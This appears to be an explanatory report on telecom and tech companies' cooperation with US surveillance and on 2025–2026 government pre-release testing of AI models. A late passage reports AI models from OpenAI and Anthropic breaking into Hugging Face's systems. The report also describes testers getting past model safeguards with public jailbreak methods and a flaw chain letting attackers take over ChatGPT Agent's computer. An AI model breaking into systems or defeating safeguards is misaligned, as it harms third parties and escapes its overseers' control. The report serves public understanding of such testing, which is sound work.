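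After the *Times* story, one company no longer wanted to supply call records on the president's authority alone and preferred to be compelled by a court order. The surveillance court began issuing such orders in May 2006. The company kept sending the same kind of records, but it now had a much better defense if its customers sued.

### Qwest's refusal

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA had been collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth, and that Qwest, the main phone company in much of the West, had refused. The newspaper later said it could not confirm that Verizon and BellSouth had contracted to provide the records. The report of Qwest's refusal is better supported. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, said that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process, and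 refused the request when he learned that it had none and did not want to seek any.

It is disputed whether the NSA punished Qwest for Nacchio's refusal. In 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling shares when he knew Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets. He maintained that he had been optimistic because he expected large secret government contracts. According to his court filings, the NSA withheld one of them after he refused a request at a meeting on February 27, 2001.

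That date is more than six months before the attacks, so the request cannot have been part of the program Bush authorized in October. Nacchio also had an obvious reason to blame the NSA. Much of the evidence he wanted to use was classified, the trial judge kept it from the jury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2009. No court tested whether the NSA had punished Qwest. If the NSA did, companies were much less free to refuse than its staff later suggested.

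### Immunity in 2008

By 2008 customers had filed about forty lawsuits over the program. In the best known, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T with the help of Mark Klein, a retired technician who described a room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. Federal judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case in 2006.

The 1978 surveillance law already protected a company that had a court order or the attorney general's certification. It was doubtful that the NSA's letters met that standard, and the government's claims of secrecy prevented the companies from showing the letters to a judge.

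Congress settled the matter in the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on July 10, 2008. A judge now had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had given no help, or had acted on a court order or another recognized legal authority. A judge also had to dismiss if the attorney general certified that the company had helped with a counterterrorism program authorized by the president, had done so between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007, and had been told in writing that the program was lawful. The program did not actually have to be lawful. The judge could reject a certification only if it was not supported by substantial evidence.

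Supporters, including a majority of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a national emergency, on assurances from the highest level of government, and could not defend themselves without revealing secrets. They also feared that companies would refuse to help in future. The evidence for that fear is mixed. Snider had wrongly expected companies to refuse after the Church Committee named the telegraph companies. But forty lawsuits are a heavier threat than bad publicity, and at least one company had stayed out of the program because of concerns about liability.

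Opponents such as Senators Russ Feingold and Christopher Dodd replied that phone companies had experienced lawyers and a thirty-year-old statute to consult, and that Qwest had asked the right question and acted on the answer. They argued that if a letter from the executive branch was enough after the fact, companies would have little reason to insist on a court order next time. They also saw the suits as one of the few ways to get a ruling on the program itself.

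Much of the debate was about who should pay when a company complies with an unlawful government request. Senator Arlen Specter proposed letting the suits continue with the government as defendant in place of the companies, which would have addressed the complaint about fairness and left the legal question to the courts. The Senate rejected his proposal, along with one from Senator Jeff Bingaman to pause the suits until the inspectors general had reported.

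Walker dismissed the cases against the companies in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge in 2012. No court ruled on whether the companies had broken the law.

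## Why did internet companies cooperate, and why did some resist?

Internet companies also worked with the NSA without being legally required to, but the known examples mostly concern computer security. Executives and officials told each other about attacks, product weaknesses and fixes, usually in classified meetings. The agency obtained users' messages mostly through a separate, compulsory process.

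### Briefings and early warnings

In about 2009, the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security and the chief executives of 18 American companies started the Enduring Security Framework. It dealt with security problems, generally classified, that no one participant could solve alone. Emails between Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, and General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, show how it worked (Schmidt and Alexander, 2013). The NSA released them under the Freedom of Information Act.

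Companies and officials first worked out what to do about a threat. Alexander then gave chief executives a classified briefing on it and asked them to commit their companies to the work. In one project, Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft were the main companies that helped secure the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer. By June 2012, a group led by Google, Apple and Microsoft had agreed on principles for securing mobile devices, and Alexander invited Schmidt to a four-hour meeting in a secure building near San Jose airport. Schmidt replied that he would be away. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had attended earlier sessions. In December 2011, Alexander had thanked Brin for the work of three Google employees and called him a key member of the "Defense Industrial Base", the official term for the companies that supply the military.

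Executives from Google, Microsoft and Intel also went regularly to a secured room at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, interviewed six people who had attended. Officials gave the executives top secret intelligence about hacking by countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and each side described how hackers had broken into its own systems. The executives answered questions about how they would help the government in a major cyberwar. Their answers were presumably not binding, but officials learned what help to expect.

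Google had a particular reason to talk to the NSA. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and tried to get into the email accounts of human rights activists. The *Washington Post* reported the next month that the company and the agency were completing an agreement for the NSA to help analyze the attack without seeing users' searches or messages. The agreement's terms are still unknown. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued for the records, but the NSA would not confirm that it had any (EPIC, *New Documents Reveal Close Ties Between NSA and Tech Companies*, 2014). According to Michael Riley of Bloomberg, officials gave Google co-founder Sergey Brin a temporary clearance so he could hear intelligence linking the attack to a unit of the Chinese army.

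Riley also reported in June 2013 that Microsoft told intelligence agencies about flaws in its software before it released the fixes. Microsoft said this gave the government an early start on protecting itself. Two officials told Riley that such warnings had also let the United States exploit flaws in software sold to foreign governments. Microsoft did not ask how agencies used the information. Riley found that thousands of companies gave agencies sensitive information and got benefits in return, including classified intelligence. Few people examined these exchanges, Riley found, beyond "a small number of lawyers, company leaders and spies". *Spooks and suits united bedfellows for country and bottom line*, a commentary in Gateway Journalism Review, found it odd that companies should earn benefits for what individuals do as a civic duty.

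The lack of rules may be more troubling than the benefits. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer then at Stanford, called information sharing between government and industry "absolutely essential" in comments that appear in ZNetwork's *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship With NSA*. But she said the way companies disclosed flaws put users at some risk, and the sharing had been happening without an established public procedure. In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protected companies from lawsuits for sharing threat information under its terms.

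### PRISM was compulsory

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published NSA slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, about a program called PRISM. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Many readers concluded that the companies had voluntarily given the agency access to their systems, and people still cite PRISM as an example of informal cooperation.

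PRISM ran on section 702 directives. Under a directive, the government sent a company identifiers, such as the email addresses of foreign targets, and the company had to hand over the messages to and from those addresses. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), an unsigned *Harvard Law Review* chapter, corrected early news reports, finding no evidence that Google or Facebook had willingly given the government direct access.

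In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey directives under the temporary law that preceded section 702, and it challenged them in court. The surveillance court ruled against it, the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in August 2008. The case was secret, so for years Yahoo got no public credit for fighting it.

The NSA also took data without asking. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Executive Order 12333 of 1981 governs most collection outside the United States. Courts and congressional committees review surveillance under FISA, but surveillance under the order is largely unchecked, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. Google could therefore have been getting the NSA's help against hackers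 and obeying its directives while the NSA was copying its traffic.

### Partners or obstacles?

Legal scholars have explained the relationship in nearly opposite ways. *The Invisible Handshake* (Birnhack and Elkin-Koren, 2003) argued that the market had produced companies the state could use. In the 1990s the US government withdrew from running the internet, and a few large companies came to control much of it, helped by laws that favored them. After September 11 the state wanted to find people who were scattered, anonymous and often abroad. The companies could help because they were few, had fixed addresses, kept records and handled users' traffic.

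Internet companies had their own reasons to help, such as stopping fraud and piracy and keeping on good terms with the authorities. Birnhack and Elkin-Koren's main example is Joseph Sullivan of the auction site eBay, a former federal prosecutor, who told a conference of law enforcement agents that the company would give them information without a subpoena. Birnhack and Elkin-Koren worried that such deals avoided review by judges, and that constitutional limits on the state would not work well when a private company collected the information. Their term for this cooperation, the "invisible handshake", also covers help that the law compels, so it is broader than informal access.

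Jon Michaels, a law professor, focused on help that no law required. His 2008 article *All the President's Spies* described "handshake" intelligence partnerships, including one with Western Union, which worked informally with the government again after 2001, decades after SHAMROCK. In 2018, his *Tech Giants at the Crossroads* called the practice "deputization" and distinguished it from obeying a court order. He argued that a company can often collect and share personal information more freely than the government can, and that customers tell businesses things on the assumption that only the business will use them.

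In Michaels's account, companies cooperate willingly but also under pressure. The government regulates them and buys from them, they don't want to be blamed if an attack follows a refusal, and they don't know what their competitors have agreed to. Michaels therefore thinks many would prefer a clear legal duty to a request, because they could then tell customers they had no choice. The phone company that asked for a court order in 2006 is an example.

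Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor, saw companies mainly as an obstacle to surveillance. In Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and three ways of doing it:

- they can refuse voluntary help, do only what the law requires and sue often ("proceduralism and litigiousness");
- they can design products that are harder to search ("technological unilateralism");
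- they can campaign to turn Congress and the public against a practice ("policy mobilization").

When companies insist on court orders and publicize what agencies do, judges and legislators have more to review. But Rozenshtein did not think companies could stand in for voters. Companies' views on surveillance are often idiosyncratic, and a company that designs a product nobody can search also blocks searches that a judge has approved.

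The scholars disagree partly because they looked at different cases. Michaels and *The Invisible Handshake* describe cooperation after September 11, much of it secret, while Rozenshtein wrote after several years of public lawsuits. Resistance is easier to count than cooperation, because a company that sues usually wants people to know, while one that agrees in a classified meeting says nothing. *Cooperation or Resistance?* concludes that companies do both and that the balance shifts with circumstances, which fits the evidence better than a general rule that they cooperate or that they resist.

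### Reasons to agree and reasons to refuse

Patriotism motivated some companies, including the phone companies that volunteered to help after September 11. But most internet companies also had something to gain or lose.

Government contracts gave companies one reason to cooperate. Privacy International dates the CIA's first cloud contract with Amazon to 2013, and by 2020 the agency was also buying from Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. A company that wants such work has reason not to offend the government, though it remains unproven that Qwest lost a contract by refusing. Access to secret information was another reason, since a company that learns how a foreign service attacks its products can defend them sooner than competitors can defend theirs. Receiving that information requires a security clearance, and a cleared executive can't freely discuss a briefing with colleagues who might object.

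Sullivan's career suggests that former officials on a company's staff make requests easier to send and to understand, but it is hard to show that they affect whether the company agrees. The phone companies' reliance on the NSA's letters suggests more clearly that legal protection mattered.

Companies had reason to refuse mostly because their cooperation might become public. Foreign customers could then move to a supplier outside the United States, users could sue, newspapers could embarrass the company and employees could protest. Companies gave some customers' objections more weight than others'. Individual users complained for thirteen years that Google scanned their Gmail messages to choose advertisements. When Google announced in 2017 that it would stop, journalists and privacy advocates attributed the decision to the discomfort of corporate customers, who pay for the service and can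 bargain over its terms.

### After the Snowden disclosures

If those reasons explain how companies behave, more companies should have resisted once their customers knew about the surveillance. More did, but only when agencies asked for certain kinds of help.

Analysts predicted that American technology companies would lose between $35 billion and $180 billion in sales. Nobody has established the actual loss, but companies acted as if the danger was serious. Google and others encrypted the traffic between their data centers. Microsoft refused to give New York prosecutors emails stored in Ireland, and won in an appeals court in 2016. It also sued over orders that stopped it from telling customers about searches, and dropped the case when the Justice Department restricted those orders in October 2017.

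Each company chose legal fights that it could win without disrupting its business. Microsoft tried to store each customer's data near the customer, so it could easily obey a rule that American warrants did not cover data stored abroad. Google and Facebook moved data around the world and would have found the rule awkward. In March 2018 Congress gave prosecutors what they wanted by passing the CLOUD Act, which extended warrants to data that American companies hold abroad. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Facebook supported it, partly because it settled the conflicts between countries' laws.

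Apple's dispute with the FBI is the best-known case of resistance. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone it could not unlock. Apple gave investigators the data it held and lent them engineers for advice. In February 2016 a judge ordered it to write software that would disable the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. The order relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts fill gaps in the law to carry out their decisions. Apple refused and published a letter to its customers. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether a company must build a tool for investigators.

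The government's lawyers said that Apple was protecting its brand, and Apple denied it. Apple did make its money from devices rather than advertising, so strong encryption did little harm to its business and set it apart from Google and Facebook. Its behavior had also changed as customers paid more attention, although the law stayed the same. Apple had obeyed at least seventy earlier orders under the same Act, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?*. In a New York drug case, after the judge asked for its view, it objected to an order of the kind it used to obey, and won.

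Public attention had influenced companies before Snowden. In January 2006 Google refused a Justice Department subpoena for users' search queries, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. A few days later Google opened a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it had refused the subpoena to get good publicity on privacy first.

Most requests never became disputes. In the first half of 2017 Facebook received 32,716 requests from American law enforcement, and Facebook, Google and Twitter each supplied at least some information in about 80 percent of cases. That year Facebook, Google, Twitter and Amazon also supported internet providers' successful campaign for Congress to remove privacy rules. Informal contacts also continued. Bloch-Wehba (2023) describes how the police influence social media companies' content rules and use the same companies'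 services to investigate crime. The Fort Meade briefings were still going on when Efrati reported on them, months after Snowden's disclosures. The companies had become warier of handing over customers' data, but they kept talking to the NSA about attacks on their own systems.

### What carries over to AI developers

Showing an agency an unreleased AI model is more like the BIOS project than PRISM. The agency doesn't receive customers' messages, so developers have less reason for the fear of lawsuits that kept one phone company out of the NSA's program. Requests for what users type into a chatbot are closer to the older disputes over email, and the same reasons for refusing apply.

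However, AI developers would find it harder to use Apple's main defense, which was that it had no means of opening the phone. Most chatbot providers process conversations in readable form on their own servers, and many developers already have reduced-safeguard versions of their models for their own tests, so they would have to refuse something they could easily provide.

Publicity still gives companies a reason to refuse. In a 2026 poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported by Common Dreams, 76 percent of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for surveillance. The question was about forced access, so the result is weak evidence of views on voluntary help. Customers also can't object to an arrangement they don't know about.

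Employees have sometimes had more influence than customers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract expire. Google then published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but it deleted those passages in 2025. Former officials are still moving into the industry. OpenAI, for example, appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024.

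A company that sells a service also has less control than one that answers requests for data. An email provider knows which messages it handed over, but a cloud or AI supplier may not know what a military customer does with its tools, and may have signed away the right to object. According to an internal Google report cited by Privacy International, the company could not restrict which services and information the Israeli government moved to its cloud. One company's refusal also accomplishes little if a competitor will do the work. When Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli military in 2025, the government apparently moved the data to Amazon.

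Reuben Steiger's *The New Surveillance State* (2026) compares the present with the years before the Snowden disclosures. Steiger was writing after the government had cited national security to justify an order affecting AI models. The models had come back into service two weeks after the dispute reached court. He argues that Americans already live under heavier surveillance than before 2013, because agencies can lawfully buy data from vendors. He thinks the central question is now less whether the government can watch people than whether a participating company may opt out.

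## What do AI testing agreements let governments see?

Since 2024, American AI developers have let CAISI, a civilian agency, test models before release under signed agreements. Testers often get a version with reduced safeguards, and staff from security agencies can join them. CAISI can't stop a release. Most public information about the terms comes from press releases.

### Agreements with five developers

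On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to access the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Memoranda of this kind have no legal force, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

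The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But testing continued, and officials renegotiated the agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

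The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models. The executive order that followed in June kept the review voluntary.

The institute's 2024 announcement was mainly about safety research and feedback to the developers. NIST's 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the agreements were also meant to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. One test can serve both purposes, but officials who want to follow the competition have a reason to keep results long after the developer has fixed the problems testers found.

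### One evaluation from start to finish

In late 2024, the US and British institutes published joint reports on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later models are far more capable, but the reports still show how a test works.

Anthropic gave both institutes access to the upgraded Claude for a limited period before releasing it on October 22, 2024. In such tests, people usually reach the model through the company's servers, much as a business customer would. The company keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can end access by closing an account. Testers run the model through hundreds of tasks automatically. Several national institutes and independent evaluators do this with Inspect, free software that the British institute wrote.

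The version testers get depends on what they want to learn. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, its safeguards worked on that request, but testers still don't know whether it could have planned the attack. Someone who gets around the safeguards, or steals the weights and retrains the model, would have access to its full ability. Testers therefore need a version with reduced safeguards to measure that ability, and the version customers will use to check how well the safeguards hold. CAISI tests both, and according to NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

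The institutes tested Claude in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They ran some of the same tests on models already on the market, including the previous version of Claude and OpenAI's o1-preview. If a new model is hardly better at a dangerous task than a model anyone can already use, releasing it adds little risk.

Some of the hacking results rest on a small number of exercises. The American testers gave Claude 40 public exercises, in which the player must break into a system or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 13 (32.5 percent), and the best comparison model solved 14. In the second report, o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model solved. The British testers also used private exercises they had written themselves, because a model may have seen public ones in training.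 On those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, Claude solved 36 percent and the best comparison model solved 29 percent.

The American testers tried publicly known methods of getting around Claude's safeguards, and most of the methods worked. The institutes noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. They called their findings preliminary because more time and resources might have changed them, and they gave no opinion on whether Anthropic should release the model. They published the report four weeks after the model's release.

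### What the developer learns

Developers get more detail than the public does. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI found ways to mislead Anthropic's safeguards and that the company then fixed these weaknesses.

OpenAI described a similar case in a September 2025 blog post. CAISI's testers had examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two security flaws. An attacker could have combined them with a known weakness of AI agents to take control of that computer and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

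Meanwhile, the British institute was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models with reduced safeguards, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. Anthropic also gave testers documents about how its safeguards were built. A government can therefore learn how a company's defenses work and where they have failed, as well as what the model can do. NIST (2025) called the changes that the two companies made "concrete security improvements". The evidence for these improvements comes from the companies and their government partners, which have little reason to describe a test that achieved nothing.

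### More than 40 evaluations, few reports

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list them, so outsiders can't tell how many models or companies they covered. A single model might account for several evaluations if testers examined it before and after release. SecureWorld argued that the count matters less than whether the assessments change "what gets released and how", and there are only a few published cases by which to judge that.

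Little has been published under the agreements, whatever their terms on publication. The center did publish an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but it needed no agreement to test them because anyone can download them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research altogether.

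### Security agencies in a civilian agency's tests

Testers need to know which of a model's answers are right to judge whether it could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and much of that knowledge is classified. The 2026 agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not explain how developers make their models available there. A developer could install a copy on a government network, but it would then have less control over the copy, and probably know less about what testers did with it, than if it ran the model on its own servers.

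Much of the testing expertise comes from other agencies. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force. Its founding members included the Defense Department (represented in part by the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security. According to NIST, evaluators "from across government" may take part in CAISI's tests, and the task force regularly gives feedback. By that account, an NSA analyst could work with a company's unreleased model even if the NSA had signed no agreement with the company. The June 2026 executive order separately gives the NSA the power to decide which models pass a classified threshold.

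This arrangement makes sense because CAISI is small and can't employ specialists in every kind of weapon, and a company would rather deal with one office than with five. A civilian host is also more likely than an intelligence agency to keep records that outsiders may one day see.

The agencies that know most about hacking also break into foreign systems, and they would want the same reduced-safeguard version of a model for that work as for testing. NIST's announcement doesn't mention any rule against using the model, or the weaknesses found in it, for another purpose, though the agreements may contain one. An agency can also change how it uses its access without telling the company. The telegraph companies that gave the NSA their traffic never learned that it had begun searching it for Americans.

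### What the agreements don't provide

CAISI has no power to block or delay a release. A company can release a model while the testers are still working, or after they have reported a serious problem.

NIST's announcements summarize the agreements without reproducing them, and it is unclear whether either side has released the full text. Neither summary gives a deadline for the government to delete the model's answers or any copy of the model. The summaries also don't cover whether an agency that joins a test may share the results with other agencies or foreign governments, or what happens to material already handed over if a company leaves. Test results can be sensitive because a list of the methods that defeated a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

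The center is also easy to change. Congress has never established it in law, and by May 2026 none of the bills to do so had passed. That spring Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up shares in the company to become the center's director, then lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, was director when the center announced the May agreements, but by November the center had no permanent leader.

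In the autumn of 2026, the center took another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The following month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

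Developers signed their testing agreements with a technical agency inside the Commerce Department. If its staff now answer to the White House, different people may be seeing the test results without anyone having amended an agreement. The White House also has other business with these companies, including contracts and disputes.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot legally require companies to share models and relies on developers' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The institute does not present itself as a regulator, and said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI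 development* (2026) that it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

Britain has published more of its paperwork, including the memoranda the government signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. These are short, non-binding statements, largely about economic growth, public services and research, with general promises to work with the AI Security Institute. They don't specify how testers get access to a model, how long the institute keeps results or which other agencies may see them. The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

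The institute's links to the intelligence agencies are partly public. In 2023 the government set up the task force that became the institute, and the task force's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. These appointments show close ties between the two organizations, but they don't show that GCHQ sees companies' models or test results.

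In September 2026 the institute's access suffered because of a request from the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to give the institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security, made the request. Neither company had confirmed it when Kelly wrote. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and claimed that American review first had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, earlier American reviews must have left the institute time to do its own, because it had typically tested models before their release.

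The administration reversed the decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The institute regained access after 17 days. Neither interrupting nor restoring the access had required anyone to cite a law or amend a memorandum.

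## How does the confidential 2026 review of new models work?

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a second way for the government to see AI models before release, separate from CAISI's tests. It concerns models that are good at hacking, and the NSA has the deciding role. The order is public, but the detailed terms are in a document called the framework, which officials finished by August 1 and went over with invited companies but did not publish. Most of what outsiders know about those terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

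### What the order provides

In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order mostly settled the matter in the spy agencies' favor. Section 3 of the text on the White House website gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, but it isn't in charge.

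Their main task was to build a classified benchmarking process that tests how well a model can attack computer systems, and to set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its own model performed.

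The agencies also had to work with AI developers to design the voluntary framework for the 30-day review. Participating developers can help choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The partners' early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, although news reports often say they end with public release. A developer that followed the whole process would show its model to the government, then to the partners, and later to everyone else. The order doesn't say how long the partners should have the model before public release, so the process could delay a launch by more than 30 days.

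The government's access has to come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The rules on use matter most to a developer worried about where its model ends up, because they would determine whether an NSA analyst who finds that a model is good at breaking into a certain kind of system may apply that knowledge in the agency's own operations. The order leaves that decision to the framework. The worry is reasonable, because the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as telling agencies to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations.

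Two clauses limit what the order does. The clause against mandatory licensing applies only to section 3 and doesn't stop officials from using other laws, as they did later in June when they put export controls on two Anthropic models. Under a clause near the end, the order gives no one rights they can enforce against the government in court. If officials shared a company's model too freely, the company would need another law or a signed agreement to sue.

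### The NSA as examiner and judge

The NSA helps write the test, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The practical argument for this is that few civilian officials know as much about breaking into computers as the NSA does. But the agency also wants capable models for its own work, which gives it a reason to set the threshold low so that it sees more of them.

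Christopher Koopman, the chief executive of the Abundance Institute, made a different complaint, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He wrote that a developer can refuse to hand over its model, but being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all", because the NSA decides through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right that section 3 provides no appeal. His point is stronger for models already on sale, which the NSA can test through an ordinary account, than for unreleased ones, which it can hardly test unless the developer provides them. The label creates no duty under the order, but it could still affect how customers see a model or how officials with other powers treat its developer.

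Secret tests make it hard for anyone else to check the director's judgment. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* lists the classified benchmark among the order's main faults. The civilian side was also publishing less at about the same time. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, written soon after Trump signed the order, addressed reports that the government had directed CAISI to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models.

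"We want access to all the models," NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said on a panel in Bethesda, Maryland, on August 27, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He added that many conversations were under way with the industry, especially with frontier model developers. He did not name the companies, say which models the NSA was using, or reveal whether any developer had given the agency access to an unreleased system. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the review was fully running or that anyone had submitted a model.

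Kosiba's wish goes well beyond section 3, which covers only models above the hacking threshold, for a limited time. He may not have been talking about the review at all. "Access" could mean using a model on the company's servers, running a copy inside a government network, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, interpreted the remarks as largely about getting the newest technology to the agency faster, which a national security directive from June had told intelligence and defense agencies to do. But if the NSA talks to the same companies about both buying and reviewing their models, a company may find it hard to treat the two requests separately. Kosiba said that a person would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

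### What came out of the August 4 briefing

The government was reviewing models before it had a framework for doing so. For example, it worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9. The framework was meant to set regular terms for this work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was complete and that officials were talking to "many more" companies than those three.

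Staff from the companies met officials the next day. Almost everything published about the meeting comes from unnamed sources, who differ on details. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended along with the large ones. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a person familiar with the meeting who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both could be right, since Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) refers to several meetings that day. Nolan also reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but does not say in what form.

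Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). They also said that the text does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and Nolan's source agreed.

The reported definition doesn't fit well with the order, whose only test is hacking ability. A model that is mediocre at hacking could still pose a national security risk by helping with biological weapons. If the sources have described the text correctly, either officials have widened the review or the definition is a loose summary of the classified threshold. A developer that doesn't know the threshold would have to ask which is true, and the framework is meant to allow that.

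Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review. This brings in more expertise than a single office would, but it also means that more people see an unreleased model, so the government would have more access to log.

According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but the published accounts leave it unclear whose employees. Nolan took it to mean the company's own staff. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it, so that limit would take away a tool they work with. Governments have rarely tried to control internal use before a model's sale. If the term instead refers to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks, of the kind the order calls for under "insider risk".

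Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This suits developers, who don't have to show unfinished work, and it means the government tests roughly what customers will get. But a company a few weeks from launch has little time to fix a serious problem and good reasons not to postpone.

Some of the danger also arises before a late review. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. OpenAI's agents were running partly on an unreleased model that was still being evaluated, so a check shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Limits on internal use, if the framework includes them, would come closer to preventing such incidents, but they would apply only for the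 30 days.

### Open models are left out

According to the same unnamed sources, the framework does not cover open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. They say it states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. Defense One also reports that the White House told major developers this in August.

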